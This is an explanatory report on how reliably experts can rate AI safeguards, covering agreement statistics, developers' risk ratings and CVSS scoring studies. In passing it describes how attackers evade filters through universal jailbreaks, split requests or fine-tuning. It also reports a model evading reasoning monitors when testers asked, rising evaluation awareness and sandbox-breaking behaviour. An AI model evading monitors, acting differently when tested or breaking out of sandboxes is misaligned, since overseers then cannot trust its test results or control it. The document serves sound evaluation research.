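# How reliably experts can rate the effectiveness of AI safety mitigations

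## What an effectiveness rating claims and how its reliability is measured

An AI safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure meant to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons or an identity check on new customers. Developers point to their safeguards when they release a powerful model, and regulators, outside graders and customers have to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Their judgement, expressed in words such as "low risk" or in numbers, is an effectiveness rating. Often there is little other evidence, because the catastrophes that the strongest safeguards are meant to prevent have mostly not happened, so nobody can count how many a safeguard stopped.

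Terms for AI safety mitigations do not have settled meanings. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 mitigations from 13 published frameworks and sorted them into 23 subcategories, from whistleblower protection to content filters, though 16 did not fit any subcategory. It also found that frameworks use "red teaming" (roughly, testing a system by trying to defeat it) for different activities done by different people. Two experts who rate "red teaming" may therefore be rating different activities, and their ratings could differ even if they agree about how effective each activity is.

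### The main kinds of safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, sorts the technical measures into five families. Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by filtering documents on weapons development out of the training data. Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests without removing the knowledge. Detection and intervention adds a monitor, such as a classifier that reads each request and answer and blocks harmful ones. Under access control, a developer might give a less restricted model only to medical researchers whose identity it has verified. Supporting ecosystem measures work outside the model, for example by helping to improve the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

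All of these safeguards have known weaknesses. Users can restore missing knowledge by pasting it into the prompt or by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples). Fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo refusal training. Attackers can evade some classifiers by splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces or spreading it across several accounts. Developers respond by combining safeguards, so a rater may have to judge the combination as well as each safeguard.

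### What the word "effective" leaves out

In an invented example, a filter sits in front of a chatbot and blocks questions about making a certain toxin. A thousand casual users ask, and those who are blocked rephrase once or twice before giving up. With the filter, 20 of the thousand get an answer; without it, all of them would. That is a 98% reduction, so "high" is a fair rating.

Now suppose five people who are practised at defeating such filters have a month with the same chatbot. In the second week they find a recipe that turns any question into a form the model answers as if it had no restrictions. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) calls this a universal jailbreak. From then on the filter stops none of their questions, so "low" is also a fair rating, even though the software has not changed. A rater who writes only "effective"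 has left out who the attacker is, and in this case the rating depends on that.

The claim must also specify the harm and the period it covers. A toxin filter may do nothing about cyberattacks, and if the five post their method online, casual users can copy it, so "high" stops being true until the developer fixes the weakness. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its models against new jailbreaks every 24 hours and commits to correcting rising risk within a month, a deadline they admit is arbitrary.

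The baseline is the easiest part of an effectiveness rating to forget. Suppose an amateur's attempt to cause some harm succeeds 1% of the time with no AI, 5% of the time with an unfiltered model and 2% of the time with a filtered one. The filter cuts the chance of success by 60%. It also removes three quarters of the risk that the model added. But the filtered model still doubles the risk compared with no AI. Three experts could each report one of these results and appear to disagree, even though they agree on every fact.

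Clymer and colleagues give an example of a complete claim. It states that an AI assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a stated threshold compared with a world without the assistant. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. To support the claim, a red team tries to get a fixed set of harmful requests answered while the developer records how many hours each success takes, adding time for the account bans that real users would face. A model then combines those hours with estimates of how long novices would need and how long they would persist. Some of those estimates come from surveys of experts, so the claim still depends on expert judgement, but on smaller questions.

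*COHORT* (2026), a paper on network defence, defines effectiveness more narrowly, as the share of attack steps that succeed before a mitigation minus the share that succeed when the same attack is run again afterwards. If the share falls from 0.70 to 0.25, effectiveness is 0.45. Effectiveness is negative if a change makes the attacker's work easier, which a scale from "none" to "high" can't record. The weakness of the method is that it replays the same attack, while a person would usually look for a way round a new obstacle.

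Guidance on testing has moved towards stating these things explicitly. The first step in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is to state what the safeguards must prevent, preferably including the attackers and the assumptions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that testers should match their effort to the attacker's assumed skill and record the match in advance. It also warns that tests with one person in one session may understate what an organised group can do.

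### Reliability, validity and calibration

Experts' ratings of the same claim can be judged separately on reliability, validity and calibration. Ratings are reliable if different raters, or one rater on different days, give the same item the same rating. They are valid if they track what they are supposed to measure, which for a safeguard is the harm it prevents. Calibration applies to stated probabilities. If a calibrated rater gives each of many filters a 30% chance of failure, about 30% of them fail.

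Ratings can be reliable without being valid. If ten graders scored every developer by counting the layers of defence in its documentation, they would agree almost perfectly. But if the number of layers had nothing to do with how often attackers get through, the scores would have no validity as a measure of effectiveness.

An analyst might give three types of filter a 90%, 95% and 99% chance of surviving a month when they actually survive 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. The order is right, so the ratings are valid as a ranking, and a customer could rely on them to choose between the filters. But the ratings are badly calibrated, and a developer that released a dangerous model because of the 99% rating would be making a serious mistake.

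Ratings can also be calibrated but unreliable. Suppose attackers break 50 of 100 filters. Rater A gives every filter a 50% chance of breaking. Rater B gives 50 filters a 90% chance, and 45 of them break. B gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and 5 of them break. Both raters are perfectly calibrated, but they disagree on every filter. Rater A's ratings also don't help distinguish weak filters from strong ones.

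A single rater's scores cannot be highly valid if they are very unreliable, because reliability limits validity (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*). In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any other measure cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a reliability of 0.49 allows a correlation of at most 0.70. Agreement among experts is therefore worth checking first, because the check requires no record of real attacks, and if agreement is poor there is no point in relying on one expert's rating.

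### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer. This percentage overstates their reliability when one answer is much more common than the other, because they will often agree by chance. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 safeguards, each call 85 of them effective, and agree on 80. If their ratings were unrelated, they would still be expected to agree on about 75.

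| | Rater 2: effective | Rater 2: ineffective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: effective** | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| **Rater 1: ineffective** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Eighty per cent sounds respectable. But two people who handed out their 85 "effective" labels at random would both say "effective" 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time and both say "ineffective" 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time. Chance alone yields agreement of 0.745. Cohen's kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

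kappa = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.055 / 0.255 ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On one common scale, 0.22 barely counts as "fair". Kappa is low here because, as the table shows, Rater 2 agreed on only five of the 15 safeguards that Rater 1 rated ineffective.

Kappa has its own drawback, since it shrinks when nearly all the items belong in one category. *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of teaching notes from the University of York, gives a formula for this effect. If two raters are each right 90% of the time, whatever the item, they agree on 82% of items no matter how many of the safeguards truly work. But their kappa is 0.64 if half the safeguards work and 0.25 if 95% do, even though the raters are equally accurate in both cases. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a health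 care study, eight raters reached 97% agreement on one checklist item with a kappa of 0.027.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, argue for abandoning kappa because it can be low even when raters mostly agree. Three evaluators in their study classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or communities. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.88, and they suggest that it might always be the better choice. For safeguards that seems wrong. One of the three evaluators had put all 57 trials in the same category, so there was little evidence that this person could recognise the other kind. In an artificial example from the York notes, one observer agrees with a colleague 80% of the time by answering "no" to everything. Kappa for that pair is 0. AC1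 works out at about 0.76, higher than the 0.71 it gives to a pair with the same 80% agreement who both identify some of the same cases. A reliability check should catch a grader who passes every safeguard without looking. The sensible course is to publish the full table of ratings, or at least kappa together with the raw agreement and the share of items in each category.

Ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high" have an order, but ordinary kappa counts a one-step disagreement the same as a two-step one. Weighted kappa counts smaller disagreements as partial agreement, and the result depends a good deal on the weights chosen. For one set of health ratings, the York notes report a kappa of 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with one common weighting scheme and 0.35 with another.

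### Numerical scores and averages

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the usual measure of reliability for scores on a numerical scale, such as the 0-to-10 severity scores that the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives to software flaws. The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. The rest comes from the raters, because some score every item more harshly than others do and because they disagree about particular items.

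If the variance between safeguards is 6, the variance due to graders' general harshness is 2 and the remaining variance is 2, the ICC for agreement is 6 / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.60. General harshness doesn't change how a grader ranks the safeguards, so the ICC for consistency, which is used when only the ranking matters, leaves it out and is 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. The ICC for agreement is the right one for a rule such as "release only above 7", because a harsh grader and a lenient grader could reach different decisions.

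Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms of the ICC. They rate values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent, and they advise applying these bands to the whole confidence interval. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that with so many coefficients available, researchers can choose whichever gives the most favorable result. Koo and Li also note that a low ICC may mean only that the rated items were similar. Kappa has the same problem when most items fall into one category.

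An average over several raters is steadier than one rater, because their individual errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the gain. If one rater has reliability r, the mean of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single rater's reliability is r = 0.70, the average of three raters has a reliability of (3 × 0.70) / (1 + 2 × 0.70) = 2.1 / 2.4 = 0.875. At a reliability of 0.70, real differences make up 0.70 of the variance and error makes up 0.30. Averaging three independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.10, so real differences make up 0.70 of the remaining 0.80, which is 0.875.

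Large groups can score very high on this measure. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, the single-rater ICC for judgements of accuracy in one group of 265 people was 0.31, while the ICC for the group's mean was 0.99. About twenty such raters would be enough for 0.90. However, the formula assumes that the raters err independently. If they have all read the same optimistic document from the developer, they share an error that averaging doesn't remove. If that error differs from one safeguard to the next, it looks like a real difference between safeguards and raises the measured reliability.

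### Scoring probabilities against what happened

When raters give probabilities and the outcomes are known, the Brier score measures how close they came. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. For a rater who gives each of two filters an 80% chance of being broken within a month:

- Attackers break the first filter: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
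- The second filter holds: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

The mean is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The score also separates the two calibrated raters described earlier. Rater A, who said 50% for everything, gets 0.25, and Rater B, who could tell weak filters from strong ones, gets 0.09.

Brier scores are also hard to interpret when the event is rare. If attackers break only 2 filters in 100, a rater who gives every filter a 2% chance of being broken scores about 0.02, close to the perfect score of 0, without having examined any of them. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from predicting the base rate every time.

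## How AI developers and rule-makers state that safeguards work

Developers of the most capable AI models publish their judgements about safeguards in several kinds of document. A frontier safety framework sets out in advance which safeguards a developer's models will need as they grow more capable. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, and the number had more than doubled that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). A system card accompanies a model's release and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports covering all its models.

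According to the Frontier Model Forum, the frameworks typically have two steps. First, the developer tests whether a model can do something dangerous enough to cross a threshold, such as giving substantial help with a chemical weapon. If it can, the developer then adds safeguards, assesses how well they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers tend to define dangerous capabilities in much more detail than effective safeguards.

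### What the rules ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both call for written accounts of how developers handle severe risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, to satisfy both. According to OpenAI, the Act calls for a description of the company's procedures for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Code calls for a public summary of largely the same information. In describing these duties, OpenAI mentions no minimum amount by which a safeguard must reduce a risk.

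The risks OpenAI covers include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". It also promises to document why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding. This documentation is useful because later readers can check whether the reasoning still holds. For example, if it assumed that nobody had published a universal jailbreak, it would no longer hold once someone did.

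OpenAI defines its three capability tiers for biological and chemical weapons fairly precisely. A Tier 2 model gives meaningful help to a novice with a basic technical background who wants to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Deciding whether a model has reached a tier still takes what OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment", but two raters would be judging the same thing because the definition specifies the attacker, the harm and the baseline. For safeguards, the only terms they have are "acceptable" and "sufficient", so they could agree that a model is in Tier 2 and still have no common scale for rating its filter.

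Readers also cannot tell whose judgement "sufficient" reflects. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older and broader set of rules, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards for its GPT-5.6 models were there to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", but the phrase does not show whether the advisory group was unanimous, divided or overruled.

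### The words in system cards and risk reports

Anthropic rates alignment risk, the risk that a model causes harm by acting against its developer's intentions, using labels such as "low" and "very low". In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again rated the risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Both increases were too small to change the label, so anyone who followed only the labels would have missed them.

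Two copies of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's servers give different overall risk ratings. In one, Anthropic wrote that its overall assessment "remains that risk is low", and in the other the same sentence has "very low". One is presumably a correction of the other, but the sentence makes sense with either rating. On 24 July, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used "very low" for Fable 5 and assessed the new model partly by comparing it with Fable 5.

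Anthropic then changed its label for the risk of catastrophic harm to "low rather than very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. It again rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

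Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says it can offer Fable to everyone because the model has "strong" safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the earlier Fable 5.1. How reassuring that is depends on how hard people looked. The statement would be true whether 30 independent attempts had failed or 3,000. After 30 failures, the true success rate could still be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence), while after 3,000 the limit is about 0.1%.

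OpenAI prefers to compare a new model with its predecessor. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, calls Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

A comparison like this shows the direction of change but not the level of risk. Suppose jailbreaks used to succeed 10% of the time and now succeed 5% of the time, but each success now gives the attacker a model that can do three times as much damage. Expected harm per attempt has risen by half, even though the safeguard fails half as often. The level of risk matters for Astra because it was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

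OpenAI itself gives another reason why the halved flags are hard to interpret. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded monitoring when testers instructed it to. If the flags came from a monitor that reads this reasoning, they could have dropped partly because the monitor missed more. OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest a real improvement, and the company stresses that the evasion appeared mostly when testers asked for it. But a second rater would want to know, for each model, how many misbehaviours the monitor catches out of those planted in a test.

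Some claims about safeguards are much easier to check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Anyone with access to the system could check that by timing it. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports a similar target for OpenAI's monitoring, which is to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Both figures measure speed after a problem has been noticed, not the share of problems that go unnoticed, which is probably more important.

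OpenAI is also working towards safety cases for the training of its most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September, the company called them an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Like the example by Clymer and colleagues, these safety cases would still rest on judgements, but a critic could dispute each judgement separately.

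The table sets the main statements side by side.

| Document | Words used | Scale | Harm and attacker | Evidence offered | Stated uncertainty | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "acceptable levels"; "sufficiently minimize risk" | Three tiers, for capability only | Severe harm, such as over 50 deaths or $1 billion; attackers from novices to experts | Model tests, expert red-teaming, outside evaluations | Safety margins; one-off tests count as a lower bound on capability | OpenAI, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group and outside experts |
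| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra overview | "significantly more robust"; "better aligned" | Comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol | Jailbreaks by users; harmful actions by the model | Internal and external jailbreak tests; simulated coding tasks | Reasoning has become harder to monitor | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, biology | "same biological safeguards" as Fable 5 | Two thresholds, for capability only | A known weapon made by someone with basic technical training | Tests before release | "some uncertainty" about the model's capability | Anthropic |
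| Anthropic, same card, alignment | "low rather than very low" | Ordered words | Catastrophic harm caused by the model | August risk report; recent incidents | "increased uncertainty" | Anthropic |
| Frontier Model Forum, report on mitigations | Residual risk is "acceptable" | Left to each developer | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous AI; attackers vary | Red teams, bug bounties, researcher access | Mitigations are at a "nascent" stage | Each developer |

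### Repeating one rating

Anthropic's "low rather than very low" is a good statement to try to reproduce, because the company has published its argument in some detail. A second rater would first have to know what counts as catastrophic, over what period and for which models. The supporting document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, focuses on Mythos 5 and another model identified only as "Model 2". The September card extends the assessment to Mythos 5.1.

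The August report's argument has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others concern misalignment that Anthropic knows about, misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and misalignment that is severe, pervasive and undetected. Further claims concern how likely safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxing are to prevent a catastrophe, and another is that the threat modelling is "sufficient".

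Anthropic considers severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely". It gives four supporting arguments, each with a weaker rating than the conclusion. It rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier Claude models and on the alignment tests, and "somewhat unlikely" based on experience with training processes it designed to be adversarial and on the particular processes used to train these models.

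To combine these, the second rater needs numbers. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, which are odds of 0.25 and about 0.54. If the rater starts from even odds and treats the four arguments as independent evidence, the odds multiply:

0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018

That is a probability of about 1.8%, and "very unlikely" seems a fair description. But the arguments may not be independent. A model that could hide its aims might pass this year's alignment tests for the same reason that its predecessors passed last year's. If the evidence overlapped completely, the four arguments together would be no stronger than the best one, and the probability would be 20%.

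The safeguards come in next. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from this kind of misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An optimist might read that as 75% and a pessimist as 55%. Assume that the misalignment would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. The optimist, who also accepts that the evidence is independent, gets 0.018 × 0.25, or about 0.45%. The pessimist, who thinks it overlaps completely, gets 0.20 × 0.45, or 9%. They have accepted every word of the argument and differ by a factor of 20. (These percentages are invented; what the second rater needs are Anthropic's own, with its view of how much the evidence overlaps.)

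Anthropic attributes the change in September to increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The new label, "Low", could therefore mean that the most likely level of risk has gone up, or that it has stayed the same while a much higher level has become more plausible. For example, a rater might see a 99% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 1% chance that it is 10%, which gives an average of about 0.2%. If the chance of the higher value grows to 10%, the average rises to about 1.1%, although the most likely value is still 0.1%. Either kind of change could justify a new label, but more testing might resolve the uncertainty, while a known increase in risk calls for better safeguards.

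Even with all this, the second rater would have reproduced a rating of risk, not of the safeguards. Anthropic designed its risk reports to assess models' capabilities and the measures against harm together. A "low" rating could describe a dangerous model with excellent safeguards or a weak model with hardly any. To rate effectiveness in the sense used here, the rater would also need an estimate of the risk without the safeguards.

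Outsiders cannot see some of the evidence because Anthropic redacts parts of its risk reports. The August report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this review is hardly independent because the assessment is about whether Claude models can be trusted.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) found another gap in the Mythos 5.2 system card, which gives little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic scores this awareness from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that it appears connected to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached 6 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The scale is clearly defined, unlike "low", but a second rater would still not know how far to discount the tests, only that they had become less trustworthy.

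### What outsiders can compare

Developers would be easier to compare if they reported the same measurements. Bengio and colleagues write that the effectiveness of current safeguards is often uncertain, and that rapid development makes it hard to test them realistically and collect systematic data. They give one comparable series, the success rate of prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get round its safeguards. The rate has been falling, but attackers with ten tries still succeed about half the time.

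The measured failure rate of a safeguard depends heavily on the number of tries. If the ten tries were independent, a 50% chance of at least one success would mean that each try had only a 6.7% chance. A developer could then truthfully report that its safeguard stops 93% of attempts, while a critic reported that it fails half the time against anyone willing to make ten. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, so neither number can be safely converted into the other. Developers would have to agree on the number of tries beforehand.

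Results that should be simpler to report are also poorly reported. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) built a common record for about 102,000 published test results from 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

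These are mostly ordinary benchmarks with definite scores, so ratings of safeguards are unlikely to be easier to check. An Evaluation Card has signals for reproducibility, completeness, who reported a result and whether it is comparable with others, but none for whether a safeguard is adequate, so a developer could fully document a useless filter.

In the same study, two reviewers independently sorted 730 recommendations from the research literature into categories, and their kappa was between 0.865 and 0.895 where each item had to go into a single category. Sorting recommendations is easier than judging safeguards, but the result suggests that people can agree well on complicated material when they have written definitions of the categories.

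### The case for judging in words

Developers have reasons, some of them good, for using words rather than numbers. There is no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so a figure such as 0.3% would look like a measurement but be an opinion. Tests don't always make up for the missing record, because strong models reach the top of the scale. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, gives this as the reason that Anthropic's conclusion involved judgement calls. It also reports that Anthropic had revised its policy in February 2026 to put less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk.

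Judgement can also make a developer more careful. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. A rule requiring stronger safeguards only after a test demonstrated the danger would have allowed the developers to release those models with weaker protection.

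Confidentiality is a weaker argument for vague ratings, though some secrecy is necessary. OpenAI points out that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and publishing exactly how a filter fails would help attackers. But a developer can usually publish a range without the evidence for it, and it can show that evidence to a few outsiders. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

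The speed of change is a better reason for caution about numbers. OpenAI argues that each new level of capability brings complexity that earlier safety arguments did not have to deal with. Ratings do go out of date quickly. Anthropic relied on a rating of "very low" for Fable 5 in its card of 24 July, and by 1 September its assessment of alignment risk had moved to "low". But a precise probability from July would have gone out of date just as fast as the verbal rating, and the remedy for both is to attach a date and the conditions that would trigger a new assessment.

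None of these arguments rules out giving a range next to the word. "Low, by which we mean between 0.1% and 2% over the next year" is still a qualitative judgement, and the people who made it may be badly wrong. But an expert who thinks the answer is 10% would know that they disagree, whereas both might sign a statement that used only the word "low".

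## Experiments in which security analysts score the same flaw

Computer security has a common rating scale with written definitions, which the AI developers' ratings lack. The scale, CVSS, scores the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, has maintained it since 2005 and publishes a specification, a user guide, worked examples and an online calculator. CVSS doesn't rate how well a defence works, but many analysts use it every week, so researchers can give them the same flaw and see how closely their scores agree.

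### How eight answers become a score

An analyst using version 3.1 answers eight multiple-choice questions. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the number that each answer contributes.

| Question | What the analyst judges | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
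| Attack Complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (the last two are higher if Scope is changed) |
| User Interaction | Whether someone else must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the harm crosses a security boundary into other components | Unchanged or changed (selects the formula) |
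| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (three questions) | How much secrecy, correctness or service is lost | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

One of FIRST's own examples is a flaw in Google Chrome. An attacker who gets someone to open a PDF containing a specially made image can run code on that person's computer. FIRST's answers are that User Interaction is required and Scope is unchanged, and the other six answers all have their worst value. The formula has one part for how easy the attack is and another for the damage:

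exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

The sum is 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are "low", 4.0 to 6.9 "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and 9.0 or more "critical", so this flaw is high. For a changed Scope, CVSS uses a different impact formula, multiplies the total by 1.08 and caps it at 10. With the other six answers fixed, there are four possible scores:

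| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| **User Interaction required** | 8.8 (high) | 9.6 (critical) |
| **User Interaction none** | 9.8 (critical) | 10.0 (critical) |

Two analysts who disagree on both questions would therefore score the same flaw 10.0 and 8.8, even if they agree on everything else, including the damage. An analyst who disagrees with FIRST on just one of the questions would rate the flaw "critical".

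Such differences matter because organisations base rules on the scores. *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of merchants who accept credit cards, whose software should have no flaw scoring above 4.

### What 196 users made of the same flaws

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users, who had used it for about six years on average. Each scored four flaws from a set of eight. The team first asked experienced analysts what they argued about at work, then focused on the three questions that came up for common types of flaw: Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. The results therefore don't show how well analysts agree on a typical question.

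The other questions were not always easier, though. In *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, the team's published answer counts, 56 of 99 users chose "high" for the Chrome flaw's Attack Complexity, while FIRST's answer is "low".

Users agreed least about Scope. On each of the five flaws that the team analysed for it, about 60% of users answered "unchanged" and 40% "changed". One participant said, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Two users picked at random would agree about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they answered by tossing coins.

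Users were also almost as likely to choose "changed" when it was the wrong answer as when it was the right one. For the two flaws where FIRST's guidance implies "changed", 39% of users chose that answer, compared with between 35% and 39% for the three where the guidance implies "unchanged".

Participants scored User Interaction inconsistently for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a malicious script to run in a visitor's browser. In the reflected form, the victim has to click a special link, and about three quarters of participants said that interaction was required. In the stored form, the attacker plants the script on the website and it runs for everyone who visits the page. Only 58% said that this form required interaction. Both sides understood the attack but disagreed about whether visiting a page counts as interaction. FIRST's examples show that it does, but many participants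 evidently did not know that.

Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the answers with the spread expected if everyone answered at random. It is 1 if all the answers are the same and about 0 if they look random. For stored cross-site scripting, 59 users called Scope unchanged and 38 called it changed. If "unchanged" is 0 and "changed" is 1, the variance of their answers is 0.241, compared with 0.25 for random answers:

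1 − 0.241 / 0.25 ≈ 0.04

All five coefficients for Scope were below 0.1. For User Interaction in stored cross-site scripting the coefficient was 0.02.

Finn's coefficient is less trustworthy for questions with more than two answers, because it treats the answers as equally spaced along a line. On Attack Vector, 70 users chose "network" for the Chrome flaw and 29 chose "local", which gives a coefficient of 0.33. For a flaw in an Android banking app, 66 chose "network", 29 "adjacent" and 4 "local". The majority was smaller, but the coefficient was higher, at 0.75, because "adjacent" is one step from "network" in the list and "local" is two. If "local" came right after "network", the same Chrome answers would give 0.83. The CVSS weights aren't evenly spaced either. The weight drops by 0.23 from "network" to "adjacent" but by only 0.07 from "adjacent" to "local", so the disagreement about the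 banking app affects scores much more than a coefficient of 0.75 suggests. The results for Scope and User Interaction don't have this problem, since each has only two answers.

Disagreements about single questions might cancel out in the final score. The answer counts include the severity band that each user reached, so they can show whether this happened. The last column below gives the chance that two random users put the flaw in the same band.

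| Flaw | Published score | Users in the published band | Chance that two users agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected cross-site scripting | 6.1 (medium) | 51% | 37% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 5.4 (medium) | 45% | 36% |
| Database (SQL) injection | 7.2 (high) | 54% | 39% |
| Server reveals its software version | 5.3 (medium) | 70% | 51% |
| Adobe Acrobat memory error | 7.8 (high) | 66% | 50% |
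| Google Chrome memory error | 8.8 (high) | 65% | 47% |
| Android banking app skips identity check | 7.4 (high) | 41% | 37% |
| Missing HTTPOnly flag | 6.1 (medium) | 46% | 32% |

On average, two users agreed 41% of the time. Much of that agreement is chance, because most ratings were medium or high. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to many raters, is about 0.07 for one group of users and 0.06 for the other. These values would probably be higher if the set had included some trivial and some disastrous flaws. But analysts often have to decide between medium and high, and on these flaws one user's rating was a poor guide to another's.

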